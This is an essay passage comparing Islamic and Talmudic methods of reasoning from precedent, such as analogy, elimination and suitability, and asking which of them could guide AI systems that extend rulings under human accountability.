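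Abraham's argument fits the way rabbis usually explained the force of precedent, but it leaves open who should be held responsible for a harmful mistake. In a ruling that the Conservative movement's law committee approved in 2019, Rabbi Daniel Nevins concluded that AI may help people make major decisions, but that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. He summarizes the ruling on his website (Nevins, in *Artificial Intelligence*). A secular developer can adopt this requirement without sharing his religious reasons.

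Like the Saudi Fatwa Robot, some other services avoid the problem by not extending rulings at all. IslamOnline's *Katara Tech Forum 2026* (2026) describes Qatar's Fatwa Chat, which searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas and refers complex new questions to human muftis. This is close to the traditional rank, described by Omran and colleagues, of a jurist who applies his school's rulings but develops no new analogies. A warning to users is a weaker safeguard. The Orthodox Union, an American Jewish organisation, released an AI study app in March 2026 and told people not to rely on it for practical halakha. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), the Talmud instructor Netanel Wiederblank wonders what purpose releasing it served.

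Abdelwahab argues that software should have a larger role because juristic reasoning has been algorithmic since the formative period of Islamic scholarship. That description is plausible for inheritance law and for parts of elimination. But his program leaves suitability to a jurist, and the schools' disagreements were often about suitability.

A general-purpose assistant cannot refer every new question to a scholar, and declining to answer also has consequences. Its developers could have trained people approve extensions in advance where a mistake would be serious and let the software apply the remaining precedents by itself, but someone at the company would have to be accountable for both.

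### Whose cases and whose reasons

Adding Islamic and Talmudic law to a field that has mostly drawn on common law is a small improvement. Since the two traditions were in contact, their agreement on a method is weak evidence about other cultures. Both also consist largely of learned men reasoning from sacred texts.

In a lecture that Abraham summarises, Rabbi Yuval Cherlow points out that halakha disqualifies gentiles, women and others from serving as judges, and argues that it would also disqualify AI. In classical Islamic theory a woman could be a mufti, but most schools did not let her be a judge. No daughters took part when al-Juwayni and al-Shirazi debated whether a father could marry off his adult daughter without her consent.

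Such exclusions affect the reasoning itself, because the people left out cannot add candidate causes to the list. A more varied group would therefore make elimination fairer and more reliable.

Defenders can answer that people outside a legal tradition can use its methods. Anyone can offer a counterexample, and a ruling with a stated cause gives outsiders a specific claim to challenge. This is a good reason to borrow the procedures, but it does not justify borrowing the old lists of purposes and relevant features.

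In Qing China, an official who found no statute for an offence could apply the closest one by analogy, but higher authorities had to approve the sentence, so the check came from superiors rather than rival scholars. Many communities care more about repairing a relationship than about treating like cases alike. Islam also provides for this. ‘Ayyad cites the instruction in Qur'an 4:35 to appoint an arbiter from each spouse's family when a marriage is in danger. A repository that records only whether a reply is acceptable may have no way to show that the families should talk first.

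In *Text, Tradition, and Reason in Comparative Perspective*, Seligman and Stone introduce a 2004 conference based on the premise that legal and religious traditions share an interpretive structure. Participants represented American constitutional law, the three major monotheistic religions and Confucianism. These traditions all have foundational texts, so the premise may not hold for cultures that pass on their norms mainly through custom or storytelling.

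AI companies have begun to consult religious leaders. In April 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the first meeting of the Faith-AI Covenant, an interfaith initiative described in Jewish Insider. Religious leaders can explain the reasoning used in their tradition, but its members may judge particular cases differently. A repository would therefore need the members' own verdicts and people who understand what counts as a good reason in that community.

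### Sorting the methods

Methods that work regardless of who made the rulings can be used outside religious law without changes. Some others need a substitute for something the religious law supplied, and a few have no use without the religious belief behind them.

| Method | Does it transfer? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a difference between two cases (*farq*, *pircha*) | As procedure | Anyone can name a difference and ask whether it matters |
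| Separating an observable cause from the wisdom behind it | As procedure | Every system has to apply rules to facts it can check |
| Comparing a new case with the original base case, not only the latest extension | As procedure | Drift does not depend on where the base case came from |
| Recording dissent with its reasons | As procedure | Later judges may need it |
| Elimination and the common feature | With changes | Search within one person's or community's verdicts |
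| Inconsistency objection | With changes | Have people judge the counterexample again first |
| Suitability | With changes | Use the community's own purposes |
| A fortiori inference, with *dayyo* as a limit | With changes | The community has to rank the cases |
| Inference from shared or superfluous words | Depends on religious premises | It assumes that every word is deliberate |
| Base cases that nobody may revise | Depends on religious premises | Their authority comes from revelation |

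Suitability will probably be the hardest to adapt. Muslim jurists disagreed about it even though they had a standard list of purposes. A repository's builders would have to learn each community's purposes from its verdicts and its members' explanations. If the builders chose the purposes themselves, they would largely be choosing the causes too.

Developers also need their own justification for acting on a cause that is only probable, because they cannot appeal to a divine command as Sunni jurists could. They can instead ask the community to judge new cases and see how often the proposed cause predicts the verdict.
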